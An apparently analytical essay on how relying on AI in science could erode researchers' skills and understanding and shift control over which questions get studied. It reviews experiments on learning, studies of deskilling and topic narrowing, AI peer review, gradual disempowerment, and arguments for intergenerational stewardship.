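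Better AI has opposite effects in the two models. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, accurate advice does harm because it replaces effort. In Peterson's model, AI does little harm if its answers cover nearly the full range of knowledge, so improving it is part of the solution. *RAG Collapse* (2026) notes that writers who all rely on Google's top results have a similar narrowing effect, although AI makes derivative text much cheaper to produce.

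Neither model is evidence that people are losing skills. For that, researchers have to test people without AI after they have been using it.

### Experiments with learners

The programming experiment that Heidari and Mohseni cite comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

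The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster.

Within the AI group, four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39 per cent. Seven who wrote the code themselves and asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. Two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so people who were already better learners may have asked better questions.

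The software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task if AI does it for them. But in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, he objects that GPT-4o was already an old model and that many participants wasted time retyping its code by hand. He also argues that faster workers may learn more overall. Someone who learned 75 per cent as much from each task but completed twice as many would learn 1.5 times as much. The experiment lasted only about an hour, so it can't test this or show whether the difference it found would persist.

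Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a larger trial, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48 per cent, and the hint-giving one by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well.

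The ordinary chatbot often got the problems wrong, so some of the harm may have come from its mistakes. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, though students might rely on it more. The hint-giving version also came with correct solutions, so the trial doesn't show how much the hints alone helped.

Other studies have found that AI can improve learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared a specially designed AI tutor with physics classes at Harvard. The 194 students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But the trial covered only two lessons and tested students right after each one. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that people learned about half a standard deviation more from a purpose-built AI system than from a plain AI assistant, but it doesn't show that they learned more than they would have without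 AI.

According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments often find that AI improves people's work while they have it but leaves their unaided ability unchanged or worse, though much depends on how the system interacts with them. The paper also notes that companies' data on everyday AI use show what people do with AI, not what they could do without it.

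A longer study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), tracked 10,419 users of the programming practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them reached two international competitions that ban AI. The results fit the idea that the competitions select for people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. Yao didn't assign people to use AI in either way, so other differences between them could explain the results.

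### Experts who get out of practice

All these studies concern people learning something new, but *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, concerns experienced doctors. Four Polish clinics had introduced an image-recognition system that highlights possible growths in the bowel during an examination, and the doctors used it for some patients but not for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

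Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. If the difference reflects a loss of skill, 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies became noticeably worse at finding adenomas within months.

There are other possible explanations. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors were also much busier in that period, when the clinics carried out 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, and they may have been tired or rushed. The study also did not test whether the doctors recovered after a few weeks without the system. It is therefore weak evidence of lasting harm, though a good reason to run a randomised trial.

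Together, these studies show that handing a task over to AI can stop people from learning it, at least in the short term. Nobody has run similar tests on whether researchers are losing the ability to do research, which takes years to acquire.

### How a field trains its successors

People become researchers through a kind of apprenticeship. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Koberda, 2026) describes how students work through examples, attend seminars, fail at problems and pick up the judgement of more experienced people. They learn to tell a strong argument from a weak one and a real obstacle from a technical nuisance. They also acquire tacit knowledge, such as which approaches have failed without much notice.

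Koberda calls offloading a task productive if it saves a person drudgery without weakening the skills they need to judge the result, and premature if doing the task is how they would have acquired those skills. Suppose a mathematician asks AI to prove a minor step in an argument, and she has proved hundreds like it. She saves an afternoon and can probably tell if the proof is wrong. A first-year student who asked for the same proof might never learn to spot a bad one.

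Mathematicians don't yet know whether AI also offers a shortcut to this kind of expertise. Koberda thinks they will need years of evidence to find out, and suggests that students train both with and without AI in the meantime.

AI could also weaken the economic incentive to train beginners. Employers and supervisors have traditionally taken on beginners partly because their work is useful. A junior programmer fixes small bugs, and a doctoral student runs routine experiments. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, each employer saves money by hiring fewer beginners and can hope to recruit experts trained elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a 2025 model by the economist Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level tasks can reduce long-term growth because experts pass on less of their tacit knowledge.

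A field would shrink slowly if fewer people joined it. Suppose a field has 900 researchers with 30-year careers, so that 30 retire and 30 join every year. If only 10 join each year from now on, the field still has 800 researchers after five years, but only 300 after 30. If nobody joins, half are left after 15 years and none after 30. With AI's help, the field's output might rise throughout, so people who judged the field by its results would see no problem.

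Recruitment can also fall before AI can replace anyone. Koberda reports that Jacob Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because he worried that a conventional project might prepare them for a career that would no longer exist.

Universities may find it harder to notice the decline because, as Koberda argues, a good thesis is no longer strong evidence of its author's expertise. Supervisors can still notice it by talking to their students. In his conversation with Koberda, Alex Kontorovich says he can quickly tell when a student has copied an AI's answer without really arguing with it.

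### Calculators and statistical software

One could also object that science has survived earlier losses of skills, as it has survived losses of understanding. Few engineers can use a slide rule, and hardly anyone extracts square roots by hand. Koberda agrees that calculators made some manual skills safely obsolete.

In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies of calculators in schools. Students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept up their pencil-and-paper skills, and many improved. The exception was fourth grade, when children are around nine or ten and still learning basic arithmetic. Sustained use in that grade seemed to hold average students back. The review supports the reply, but it also fits Koberda's distinction, since calculators seem to have done harm where they replaced practice that students still needed.

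Statistical software is a less reassuring precedent. Biologists who use it don't need to know the formulas, but they still need to know which test suits their data, and the software will usually produce a number even if they choose the wrong one. Such mistakes have done limited harm partly because statisticians can find them.

In both cases people kept the skills needed to judge the result. A shopkeeper who can't do long division can still see that a bill of £4,000 for a loaf of bread is wrong. The reply therefore holds for any research skill that people can lose and still tell good work from bad. It fails if that judgement comes from years of practising the skill, as Koberda thinks it does in mathematics.

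### Whether lost skills can be recovered

If people lose research skills, they might be able to get them back. Peterson mentions Roman concrete. People lost the recipe, and scientists were still trying to explain the concrete's durability in 2023.

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. The government made it until 1989 and then closed the plant, but needed more when it later decided to refurbish the warheads. A 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office found that the responsible agency no longer knew how to make Fogbank, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had retired or left. The difficulties added $69 million to the cost of the programme and delayed it by at least a year.

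Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as well as they could reconstruct it, but the product was not good enough. Los Alamos National Laboratory explained why in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009). One ingredient had originally contained an essential impurity, which modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so their successors had to understand the material better than they had in order to make it again.

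People recovered this skill within a generation, about 20 years after they stopped using it, but they had unusual advantages. They had some records, a large budget, and the original material to compare their attempts with. Most importantly, they had lost only one technique while the rest of chemistry carried on, so there were plenty of trained chemists to work on the problem. A field that had stopped training researchers altogether would have to train new ones before it could start.

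Such a field would still have its books and papers, whereas the Tasmanians who stopped making bone tools had no written record. If the AI systems were still running, they could also teach. People could therefore probably reverse the decline within a generation if they noticed it while some experienced researchers were still working. Recovery would be much harder if they noticed only when the systems failed, after the last people who had done research without them had retired.

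## Who decides what gets discovered

Premise 5 is that people will stop deciding what to investigate. This could happen even if they kept all their understanding and skills. Choosing what to investigate involves several decisions, and people might lose control of some while keeping control of others.

### Four decisions

Suppose a government's goal is for fewer people to suffer from dementia. Researchers then choose a question, such as whether clearing a certain protein from the brain slows memory loss, and a method, such as a drug trial with 2,000 patients. If patients who take the drug decline a little more slowly but sometimes have bleeding in the brain, somebody has to judge what the result means and whether the drug is worth using.

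Governments, companies and charities set most research goals today. Jimenez and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, note that the European Commission and national governments are developing strategies for AI in science. Control over research goals could pass to AI companies before it passes to AI systems, because a company that owns the most capable system can decide which diseases or conjectures it works on. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) lists, as one risk of AI-driven science, that political and industrial actors could capture the scientific agenda.

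Researchers choose most of the questions, within limits set by their funders. AI systems have started to share this work. According to Dnews' *Γιατί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη δεν μπορεί να κάνει καλή επιστήμη*, the nonprofit FutureHouse used its system Robin to look for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common eye disease. Robin proposed treatment strategies, picked candidate molecules and designed experiments, which people carried out. The team said this was about 200 times faster than the usual process. People chose the disease, assessed the hypotheses and checked the results, but Robin helped choose the narrower questions.

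Researchers also choose the methods, and they may hand this decision to AI more readily than any other. Chemists already use AI models to help plan each step in building a complex molecule, as Long Now describes.

Reviewers, editors and regulators judge results. In mathematics, a formal verifier can now determine whether a proof is correct, but not whether it matters. Marchal and colleagues think human review of AI agents' work could become obsolete. They also imagine AI "archivists" that reorganise stores of knowledge, which would affect which results people can still find and read.

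### How AI use already affects topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) is the largest study of how AI use relates to what scientists work on. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to identify, from titles and abstracts, the papers that used AI. BERT's F1 score was 0.875 on a sample that experts had labelled by hand. A model would get that score if seven of every eight papers it flagged used AI, and if it found seven of every eight that did. BERT flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

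Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't. Ambitious scientists therefore have good reasons to use AI, regardless of its effect on their field.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using another model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. Random batches of AI papers were 4.63 per cent less spread out than batches of other papers, and the difference appeared in all six disciplines. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Researchers were gathering around popular results without engaging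 much with each other's work.

Scientists who use AI seem to work on topics with plenty of data. A topic's funding priority and earlier impact had almost no relation to how much scientists used AI on it. Hao and colleagues compare this to searching under a lamp post, and worry that science will neglect questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena.

The design doesn't show that AI caused the narrowing. Scientists who already worked on data-rich topics may have had more use for AI. Hao and colleagues found that AI users published more and were cited more than non-users with similar early careers, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause. Their comparison of AI papers with other papers also doesn't show whether science as a whole became narrower. Fewer than 1 in 100 papers used AI, so any direct effect on the whole was probably small.

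This study also mostly uses "AI" to mean older techniques for finding patterns in data, and the results for language models are preliminary. Even if AI caused all of the narrowing, people still chose the topics. The study is therefore some evidence that a tool can influence people's choices, which is a much weaker claim than premise 5.

### Aiming for what AI can use

The economist Joshua Gans offers a reason why scientists might adjust their questions to suit AI. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, places questions along a line, like possible doses of a drug. Suppose scientists know the effects of 10 mg and 50 mg. A doctor can estimate the effect of a dose in between, but her estimate gets less certain further from the known doses. Its variance, a measure of uncertainty, is

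d × (X − d) / X

where X is the gap between the two known doses and d is the distance to the nearer one. At 15 mg the variance is 5 × 35 / 40, or about 4.4. At 30 mg it is 10. If the doctor won't act on an estimate with a variance above 5, she can only use doses within about 6 mg of a known one. An AI system that could fill the whole gap would give her the right answer for every dose from 10 to 50 mg. It still couldn't tell her what happens at 100 mg.

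Scientists in the model earn more when their discoveries are more useful to people like this doctor, but questions further from existing knowledge take more resources to answer. Without AI, a scientist might aim 10 steps beyond what people know. If AI can fill only small gaps, say of two steps, she ignores it. If it can fill gaps of eight steps, she may aim for eight instead of 10, so that AI can answer everything in between. Gans calls this "working to the AI". If it can fill gaps of 15 steps, she aims for 15, and science advances in bigger steps than before.

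AI could make research less adventurous for a while and then more adventurous. Gans thinks even the less adventurous stage improves efficiency, because decision-makers get more use out of the nearer discovery. He also finds that scientists without AI tend to be more cautious than is best for society, and that sufficiently capable AI can correct this.

The model's main limitation is that its AI only fills gaps between existing discoveries, so people always do the exploring. The mathematical results of 2026 make that assumption seem outdated. The model can explain how human researchers might adapt to a useful tool, but it doesn't cover AI systems that choose their own questions.

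### Writing for AI evaluators

Researchers also choose questions they expect reviewers to like. Heidari and Mohseni cite a warning by Hochberg and Thrall, in *AI will reorganize science* (2026), that science may reorganise around AI evaluators. If an AI system scores papers or grant applications, researchers will learn what it rewards. A young chemist whose unusual proposals keep scoring badly will probably start proposing something else. This can happen even if the system has no aims of its own.

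AI evaluators are already in use. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that AAAI-26, a large AI conference, used them on all 22,977 submissions to its main track. The number of papers is growing faster than the number of qualified human reviewers, so other organisers will be tempted to do the same.

*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) points out that even under human oversight, automated signals affect what people pay attention to and what research they choose to do. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, adds that just knowing which issues an AI report will cover may change what human reviewers investigate.

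Another problem is that AI reviewers resemble each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found an overlap of 21.0 per cent between the reviews in pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3.1 per cent in pairs of human reviewers. Suppose an unusual paper has a 25 per cent chance of being accepted by any one reviewer. If its authors try five journals, each with one reviewer who judges independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 76 per cent. If all five journals use the same AI system and it always gives the same verdict, the chance stays at 25 per cent. Human reviewers are not fully independent, but because they disagree, an unusual paper has more than one chance.

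*The Industrialization of Research* describes a possible outcome in which AI systems write papers, other AI systems review and accept them, and later AI papers cite them. People might still formally set the goals of research, but they would have little say in what counted as achieving them.

### Beliefs that become fixed

Tianyi Qiu and colleagues describe another kind of feedback in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). Language models learn people's beliefs from what people write and repeat those beliefs to users. The users become more confident in these beliefs and write them down again, and developers train new models on that writing. Unlike model collapse, this loop involves people's beliefs as well as training data. After enough rounds, a belief could become very hard to dislodge even if it was false.

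Qiu and colleagues tested the idea with simulations and with records of real conversations with GPT models. They found that the conversations became less diverse after new versions came out, and stayed that way. This fits the hypothesis, but who used the models, and why, may have changed at the same time.

A similar loop could affect the choice of research questions. Suppose 60 per cent of researchers in a field favour one theory of a disease and 40 per cent favour another. They all consult a model that recommends the majority view, and each year one in ten of those who still favour the second theory switches to the first. After ten years only 14 per cent still favour the second, although nobody has learned anything new about either theory. A good experiment could break the loop, but few researchers would still want to run it.

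### The argument from competition

So far, AI has influenced people's decisions, but people still make them. The argument from competition is that people will hand these decisions over to AI, because institutions that wait for human judgement will lose to those that don't.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about society in general. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on human work, so they can't neglect people's needs for long. As AI replaces that work, this dependence weakens. People also lose some of their deliberate influence, because those who earn less have less to spend. A company that insists on close human oversight falls behind its rivals. People can lose influence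 in this way without anyone seizing power or any AI system rebelling.

"Gradual Disempowerment" concentrates on the economy, culture and the state, but says that analogous arguments could be made about research. Today a government that wants a new weapon needs physicists who are willing to build it, and a company that wants to hide a drug's side effects has to worry that one of its scientists will object. If AI systems did the work, these informal checks would disappear, even if every law about research stayed the same.

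In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, the programmer Fernando Borretti (2026) applies the argument to mathematics. He expects AI systems to discover new mathematics, other AI systems to use it in science, and others to turn the science into engineering. No person would need to understand any of it, and firms that kept people involved so they could understand it would be "outcompeted by those which don't". He thinks competition would also make people lose control over which problems are studied, because at some point telling the system what to work on would produce worse results than giving it a proof checker and leaving it alone.

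Borretti argues that the survival of human chess, despite far better computers, doesn't show that human mathematics will survive too. Nobody gains much from a better chess program, so there is no competitive pressure to replace human players, whereas better mathematics is useful in physics and medicine. He admits that he states his predictions more firmly than he holds them, and he denies that human obsolescence is inevitable, since people can choose against it.

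The competitive pressure to let AI choose experiments is stronger when human judgement takes a long time compared with the rest of the research. Suppose a committee needs three months to choose each experiment, and the experiment takes a month. A laboratory with a committee runs three experiments a year, and one that lets AI choose immediately runs 12. For a drug trial that takes six years, the same three-month delay adds only about 4 per cent. The pressure is therefore strongest in software and mathematics and much weaker in medicine.

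Rules can also remove the disadvantage of waiting. If every company needs a regulator's approval to sell a drug, none of them gains by skipping it. This works less well between countries, because no regulator has authority over all of them. Some institutions hardly compete in this way. A university department that takes a year to choose its research topics may lose prestige, but it doesn't go bankrupt as a slow company might.

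### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out how people react. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and that society in their scenario slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, argued about them and organised against them, and this has changed how the technologies developed. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through.

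This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making resistance harder. But they don't show that this influence would always outweigh the opposition. In mathematics, people have noticed, as the angry audience at Ken Ono's talk in Berkeley showed.

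Jedlička makes a good case that there will be resistance, but not that it will succeed. Conflict could also increase the competitive pressure. He says the United States and China are both developing AI partly for military purposes. A government that fears a rival is less likely to wait for a committee to decide.

### Whether control of goals is enough

Someone might accept all this and reply that people can still set the goals, much as patients do when they tell a doctor they would rather have two good years than four bad ones. Patients don't need to understand the drugs to make that choice, and it is the most important one.

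However, people who agree on a goal may disagree strongly about how to pursue it. "Reduce deaths from heart disease" could lead to a new drug, a tax on salt or a genetic test for newborn babies. Even choices of method can involve values, as Heidari and Mohseni point out, because researchers have to decide how much evidence is enough when a mistake would have serious consequences. A society that set only the broadest goals would leave many of its disagreements for AI systems or their owners to settle.

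People also need a way to tell whether a goal has been met. They can count deaths from heart disease without understanding the research that reduced them. If the goal is to make an ecosystem more resilient over 200 years, they may have to rely on AI to measure progress as well as to make it. Control of goals is therefore most useful where people can check the results independently, at level 3 or better on the scale of dependence. At level 4, people could give instructions but would not know whether the AI had followed them.

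### Whether research still needs human taste

Another reply is that AI lacks taste, the sense of which problems are worth working on. There is some evidence for this. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* that AI still needs human imagination and judgement. They invited researchers who had written 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge ideas that language models had derived from their own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with these experts, which is a reason to be careful about AI evaluators.

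Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, similarly contrast powerful tools for design, such as AlphaFold, with subtler ones for generating questions. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives a historical example. In the nineteenth century James Clerk Maxwell replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with four equations, which implied the existence of undetected waves that later made radio possible. An AI system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted those measurements perfectly without leading anyone to radio. The article warns of a "hypernormal science" that gets better at prediction but worse at asking new kinds of question.

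All this describes present systems. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, Binz and colleagues (2025) allow that AI may eventually generate better hypotheses than scientists do, and Borretti expects it to surpass people in taste. Surpassing people in taste may take longer than proving theorems because judgments of taste take longer to check. Mathematicians took decades to learn how valuable Langlands's letter to Weil was, whereas a verifier can check a proof in minutes. Borretti takes this kind of objection seriously but thinks it won't hold for long, given the money and talent devoted to the problem. That investment is a reason to expect progress, but not a basis for predicting when it will come.

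The experts in Bao and colleagues' study could also be wrong. They judged which ideas looked promising, and many ideas in the history of science looked unpromising to experts at first but later proved important. If AI systems began to pick questions that experts dismissed but that later turned out to matter, human taste would no longer justify letting people choose what to study, and they would need a different reason to keep that choice.

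### Whether an AI could choose for us

An AI system that understood human values perfectly could work out which research people would most want and then do it. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this might serve the public better than the present arrangement, in which scientists and funders choose most questions with little input from the people affected.

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a society should choose what to research. He argued that which truths are worth finding depends on people's interests, not on nature itself. In what he called well-ordered science, research follows the priorities that representatives of different groups would agree on after learning about the possibilities and about each other's needs. He preferred this to a simple vote because voters might know little about what research could achieve. Suppose city residents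 want research on asthma and farmers want research on crop disease. After talking, the city residents may learn that the crop disease threatens their food supply, and the farmers may learn how many children are in hospital with asthma. Both groups might then change their priorities.

Heidari and Mohseni use Kitcher's account to argue that an AI system could not choose research priorities for people. People form their values partly by deliberating, so a system cannot look them up as fixed facts. They compare the choice to an election. Even if an AI system could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens having deliberated and voted.

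Kitcher's account gives them less support than this suggests, so their case has to rest on the election analogy alone. He asked only that research match what such a deliberation would have chosen, whether or not it took place. An AI system that could predict the outcome of the ideal discussion between farmers and city residents might therefore meet his standard better than any real committee.

The case for public deliberation is convincing for some decisions. Someone who loses a vote has at least had a chance to persuade others, and so has a reason to accept the result. A forecast doesn't provide that reason. But a chemist doesn't need public authority to test one molecule before another, and Heidari and Mohseni agree that routine choices can be delegated. They reserve deliberation for research priorities and the meaning of major findings. They would also welcome AI that proposed research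 agendas, as long as people set the standards for judging them, could state their reasons for accepting one, and had real power to say no.

The analogy also doesn't show how much people should give up to choose for themselves. If a disease would be cured ten years sooner with an AI system setting research priorities than with a parliament setting them, choosing the parliament would mean that some people die who could have been cured. Heidari and Mohseni accept that a society may sometimes put speed before understanding, but they want that decision to be made democratically too.

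### Choosing among questions nobody understands

Deliberation of this kind requires people to know roughly what they are choosing between. Members of parliament already vote on funding for particle physics that few of them could explain. They can do this because they can consult physicists, who often disagree in public about whether a new machine is worth the cost. If no human understood the options, members would have to ask AI systems what each option meant.

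People could still choose between research programmes that nobody can follow by comparing their predicted consequences. Suppose an AI system proposes two such programmes, and predicts that one will lead to cheaper batteries and the other to better weather forecasts. People know how much they want each of these, and if the system has made many such predictions before, they can look up how often it was right. This works for programmes that bring visible benefits within a few years. It fails for research whose benefits are a century away, and for questions that people would pursue only out of curiosity, because nobody can be curious about a question they can't grasp.

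Whoever draws up the list of options also strongly influences the choice. If an AI system considers 10,000 possible programmes and shows ten to a committee, the committee makes the final decision, but the system has already rejected 99.9 per cent of the alternatives. Human advisers also narrow the options, but with human advisers the committee can ask a second group of experts what the first left out, and may be able to follow their answer.

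Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a committee is really choosing. Heidari and Mohseni note that nobody can observe whether a person "chose" a hypothesis that an AI system had ranked first. A committee that approves 99 out of 100 of an AI system's recommendations may be getting excellent advice, or it may have stopped reading the proposals. One way to find out would be to slip in a few proposals that the committee ought to reject and see whether it does. But if the questions were beyond human understanding, nobody could write the bad proposals without an AI system's help.

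## What would be lost, and proposals to prevent it

Humanity already has lasting dependencies that few people regret. If farming stopped, most of the world's eight billion people would starve, and no amount of training would let them all live by foraging. So if AI systems were reliable and well-intentioned, depending on them for knowledge might be no worse than depending on farms for food, even if people could never again do without them.

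One difference between depending on farming and depending on AI is that people understand farming. When a harvest fails, agronomists can find out why, and farmers can argue with them about what to plant next year. Whether lasting dependence on AI would be bad therefore depends largely on why that kind of understanding matters.

### Three reasons to want understanding

One of the three reasons Heidari and Mohseni give is that understanding is valuable in itself, beyond the knowledge that comes with it. Someone who works out why most coasts have two high tides a day, and not one, has achieved more than someone who reads in a table that they do, even if they never use the explanation.

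Another reason is that people who understand what they rely on can anticipate failures, find the cause and fix it, like the scientists in the earlier example who understood the soil bacteria when wheat yields collapsed.

The last reason is collective self-determination, which means that people decide together what their society should pursue. Heidari and Mohseni argue that people can't contest or correct what they don't understand, so a society could have great power over nature and still not govern itself.

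Heidari and Mohseni accept that the practical reason would matter less if researchers showed beyond doubt that AI systems were accurate and pursued human ends. But they think the other two reasons would matter as much as before.

The practical reason would still hold, because people could lose a trustworthy system in a war or if the company that ran it went bankrupt. They would also need to understand the evidence that the system was trustworthy. If they relied on other AI systems to judge that evidence, they would be at level 4 on the scale of dependence, where nobody can independently confirm that a system is reliable.

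Understanding would still be valuable in itself even if AI were proven trustworthy, but that value gives people no reason to manage without AI. If AI tutors taught physics so well that most adults understood it better than today's graduates do, people would have gained understanding by depending on AI.

Self-determination survives too, but it probably requires less understanding than scientists have now. Citizens need experts who can explain the main options and their likely consequences, but they don't seem to need someone who understands every enzyme. A society could also decide to depend on AI, but if the dependence were lasting, the children of the people who voted for it couldn't vote to end it.

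### What people owe to later generations

Hadari and Koberda base their main argument, which they call intergenerational epistemic stewardship, on those later generations. They want it to hold even if the frontier of mathematics is permanently beyond human reach, so it can't rely on human mathematicians being useful. The argument has four steps.

1. Human flourishing is worth pursuing for its own sake, and it includes developing and using one's imagination, reasoning and judgement.
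2. Taking part in intellectual life is an important part of flourishing, even for someone who works out what others already know.
3. People alive today have obligations to later generations, including an obligation to preserve the conditions in which later people can develop their abilities.
4. People learn to take part in intellectual life through a kind of apprenticeship, which each generation has to pass on deliberately.

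They conclude that people alive today should not destroy the communities and institutions that make this apprenticeship possible.

The view of flourishing comes from Aristotle and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Someone who thinks a good life consists only of pleasure would reject it, and Hadari and Koberda don't claim to have an argument that would convince such a person. They present their starting points as moral commitments.

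The claim about intellectual life is plausible for people who want such a life. A student who proves for herself that there are infinitely many primes gains something, even though Euclid proved it about 2,300 years ago. Many people live well without proving theorems, but the argument requires only that those who want to take part can.

Most people accept some obligation to later generations but disagree about what it includes. If people in 2100 inherit a working tradition of mathematics, they can still abandon it, as they might if they prefer more cures to more mathematics seminars. They may struggle to revive it if they inherit only its books. Hadari and Koberda add that nobody can assume AI systems would restore a lost tradition, though they treat this only as extra support for their case.

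The step about apprenticeship is the best supported, given how much researchers learn from each other that they never write down.

The obligation of stewardship is modest, which makes it fairly easy to accept. It doesn't require people to produce frontier results or keep exclusive control of mathematics, and it doesn't protect today's journals and departments. However, a country could meet it with a few thousand well-trained mathematicians while its hospitals depended entirely on AI. Stewardship is a good reason to resist premise 4, the loss of research skills, but it does little to address who directs research or how much people depend on the results.

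Hadari and Koberda also make shorter arguments, including that people need shared frameworks for discussing and criticising what they know, and that dependence on systems nobody can question or replace is a form of domination.

### The lives that slower research would cost

Critics of human-led science can fairly ask why anyone should wait for human understanding before using a discovery. Surgeons began using general anaesthesia in the 1840s and still had no full account of how it worked more than a century later. Had they waited for one, generations of patients would have been awake during surgery. Suppose AI systems could cure a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, and keeping people in charge of the research delayed the cure by three years. About 300,000 people would die because of the delay, and its defenders would have to explain to their families what it achieved.

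Heidari and Mohseni reply that their rules govern only which findings science records as understood and don't restrict which treatments people may use. Doctors can prescribe a drug as soon as it passes its trials, while researchers try to explain it. They also argue that using what nobody understands makes people less able to foresee and correct the consequences. In the extreme case, they think humanity's survival requires that people be able to rebuild or replace the systems they depend on.

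The reply about drugs fully answers the point about anaesthesia. But it limits what the rules can prevent, because people come to depend on things by using them, however those things are described in the scientific record. A country could use 500 medicines, each honestly described as not yet understood, and be unable to replace any of them.

Heidari and Mohseni concede that in extreme urgency people may put speed first, even in how the research is done, and that explaining treatments that already work takes resources away from finding new ones. Suppose a programme finds ten treatments a year, and each saves 1,000 lives in that year and every later one. If the programme spends a fifth of its budget on explanation and finds only eight a year, it saves about 110,000 fewer lives over the first ten years.

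Scientists today could answer that explanations are worth seeking because they lead to better treatments. Heidari and Mohseni can rely less on that answer, because they assume that AI does research better than people, and an AI system might use an explanation that no person had grasped. They say instead that their three reasons for understanding justify what is given up to get it. How convincing this is depends on how often treatments that nobody understands go badly wrong, and AI-designed treatments are too new to have much of a record.

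### Building AI scientists and changing the institutions

In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez and colleagues argue for pressing ahead with AI research while reforming the institutions around it. They think discovery is increasingly limited by how much information people can process and how many hypotheses they can test. Researchers follow their intuition to a few promising models and leave most possibilities unexplored. Some of the team built Denario, a group of cooperating AI agents that search the literature, write code and test ideas. In one demonstration, Denario identified the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of a mathematical defect.

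One proposal is to set good rules for AI science, much as traffic codes and driving licences made it possible for millions of people to use cars. Papers that used AI agents could come with a machine-readable record of what the agents did and with code that others can rerun. A person would have to authorise any physical experiment before an AI system started it, and the laboratory would log the decision. Funders would support unusual methods and independent attempts to repeat results, so that groups consulting the same models didn't all do the same thing.

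This would give people most of the benefits critics of human-led science have in mind. It also addresses premises 4 and 5, since Jimenez and colleagues want careers to reward depth and insight over the number of papers. But they acknowledge that much of it doesn't exist yet. Few funders track how varied their projects' methods are, and nobody has settled how a working laboratory should handle authorisation.

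They also expect people to keep the job of framing meaningful questions and recognising which results matter, because AI explores possibilities latent in existing knowledge. If AI systems learned to frame good questions, this part of the case would weaken. Heidari and Mohseni avoid the problem by assuming from the start that AI is better.

### A test for handing over tasks

Heidari and Mohseni propose two conditions for delegating a research task to AI. First, the research community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims without AI, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must continue to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. The first condition is aimed at premises 3 and 4, and the second at premise 5.

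Which tasks researchers can hand to AI without losing understanding depends on the field. Someone reviewing all the published trials of a drug can let AI find and sort the papers, because most of the understanding comes from putting the results together. An anthropologist who lives with a community to study it can't hand over the conversations in the same way, because she learns through her relationship with the people.

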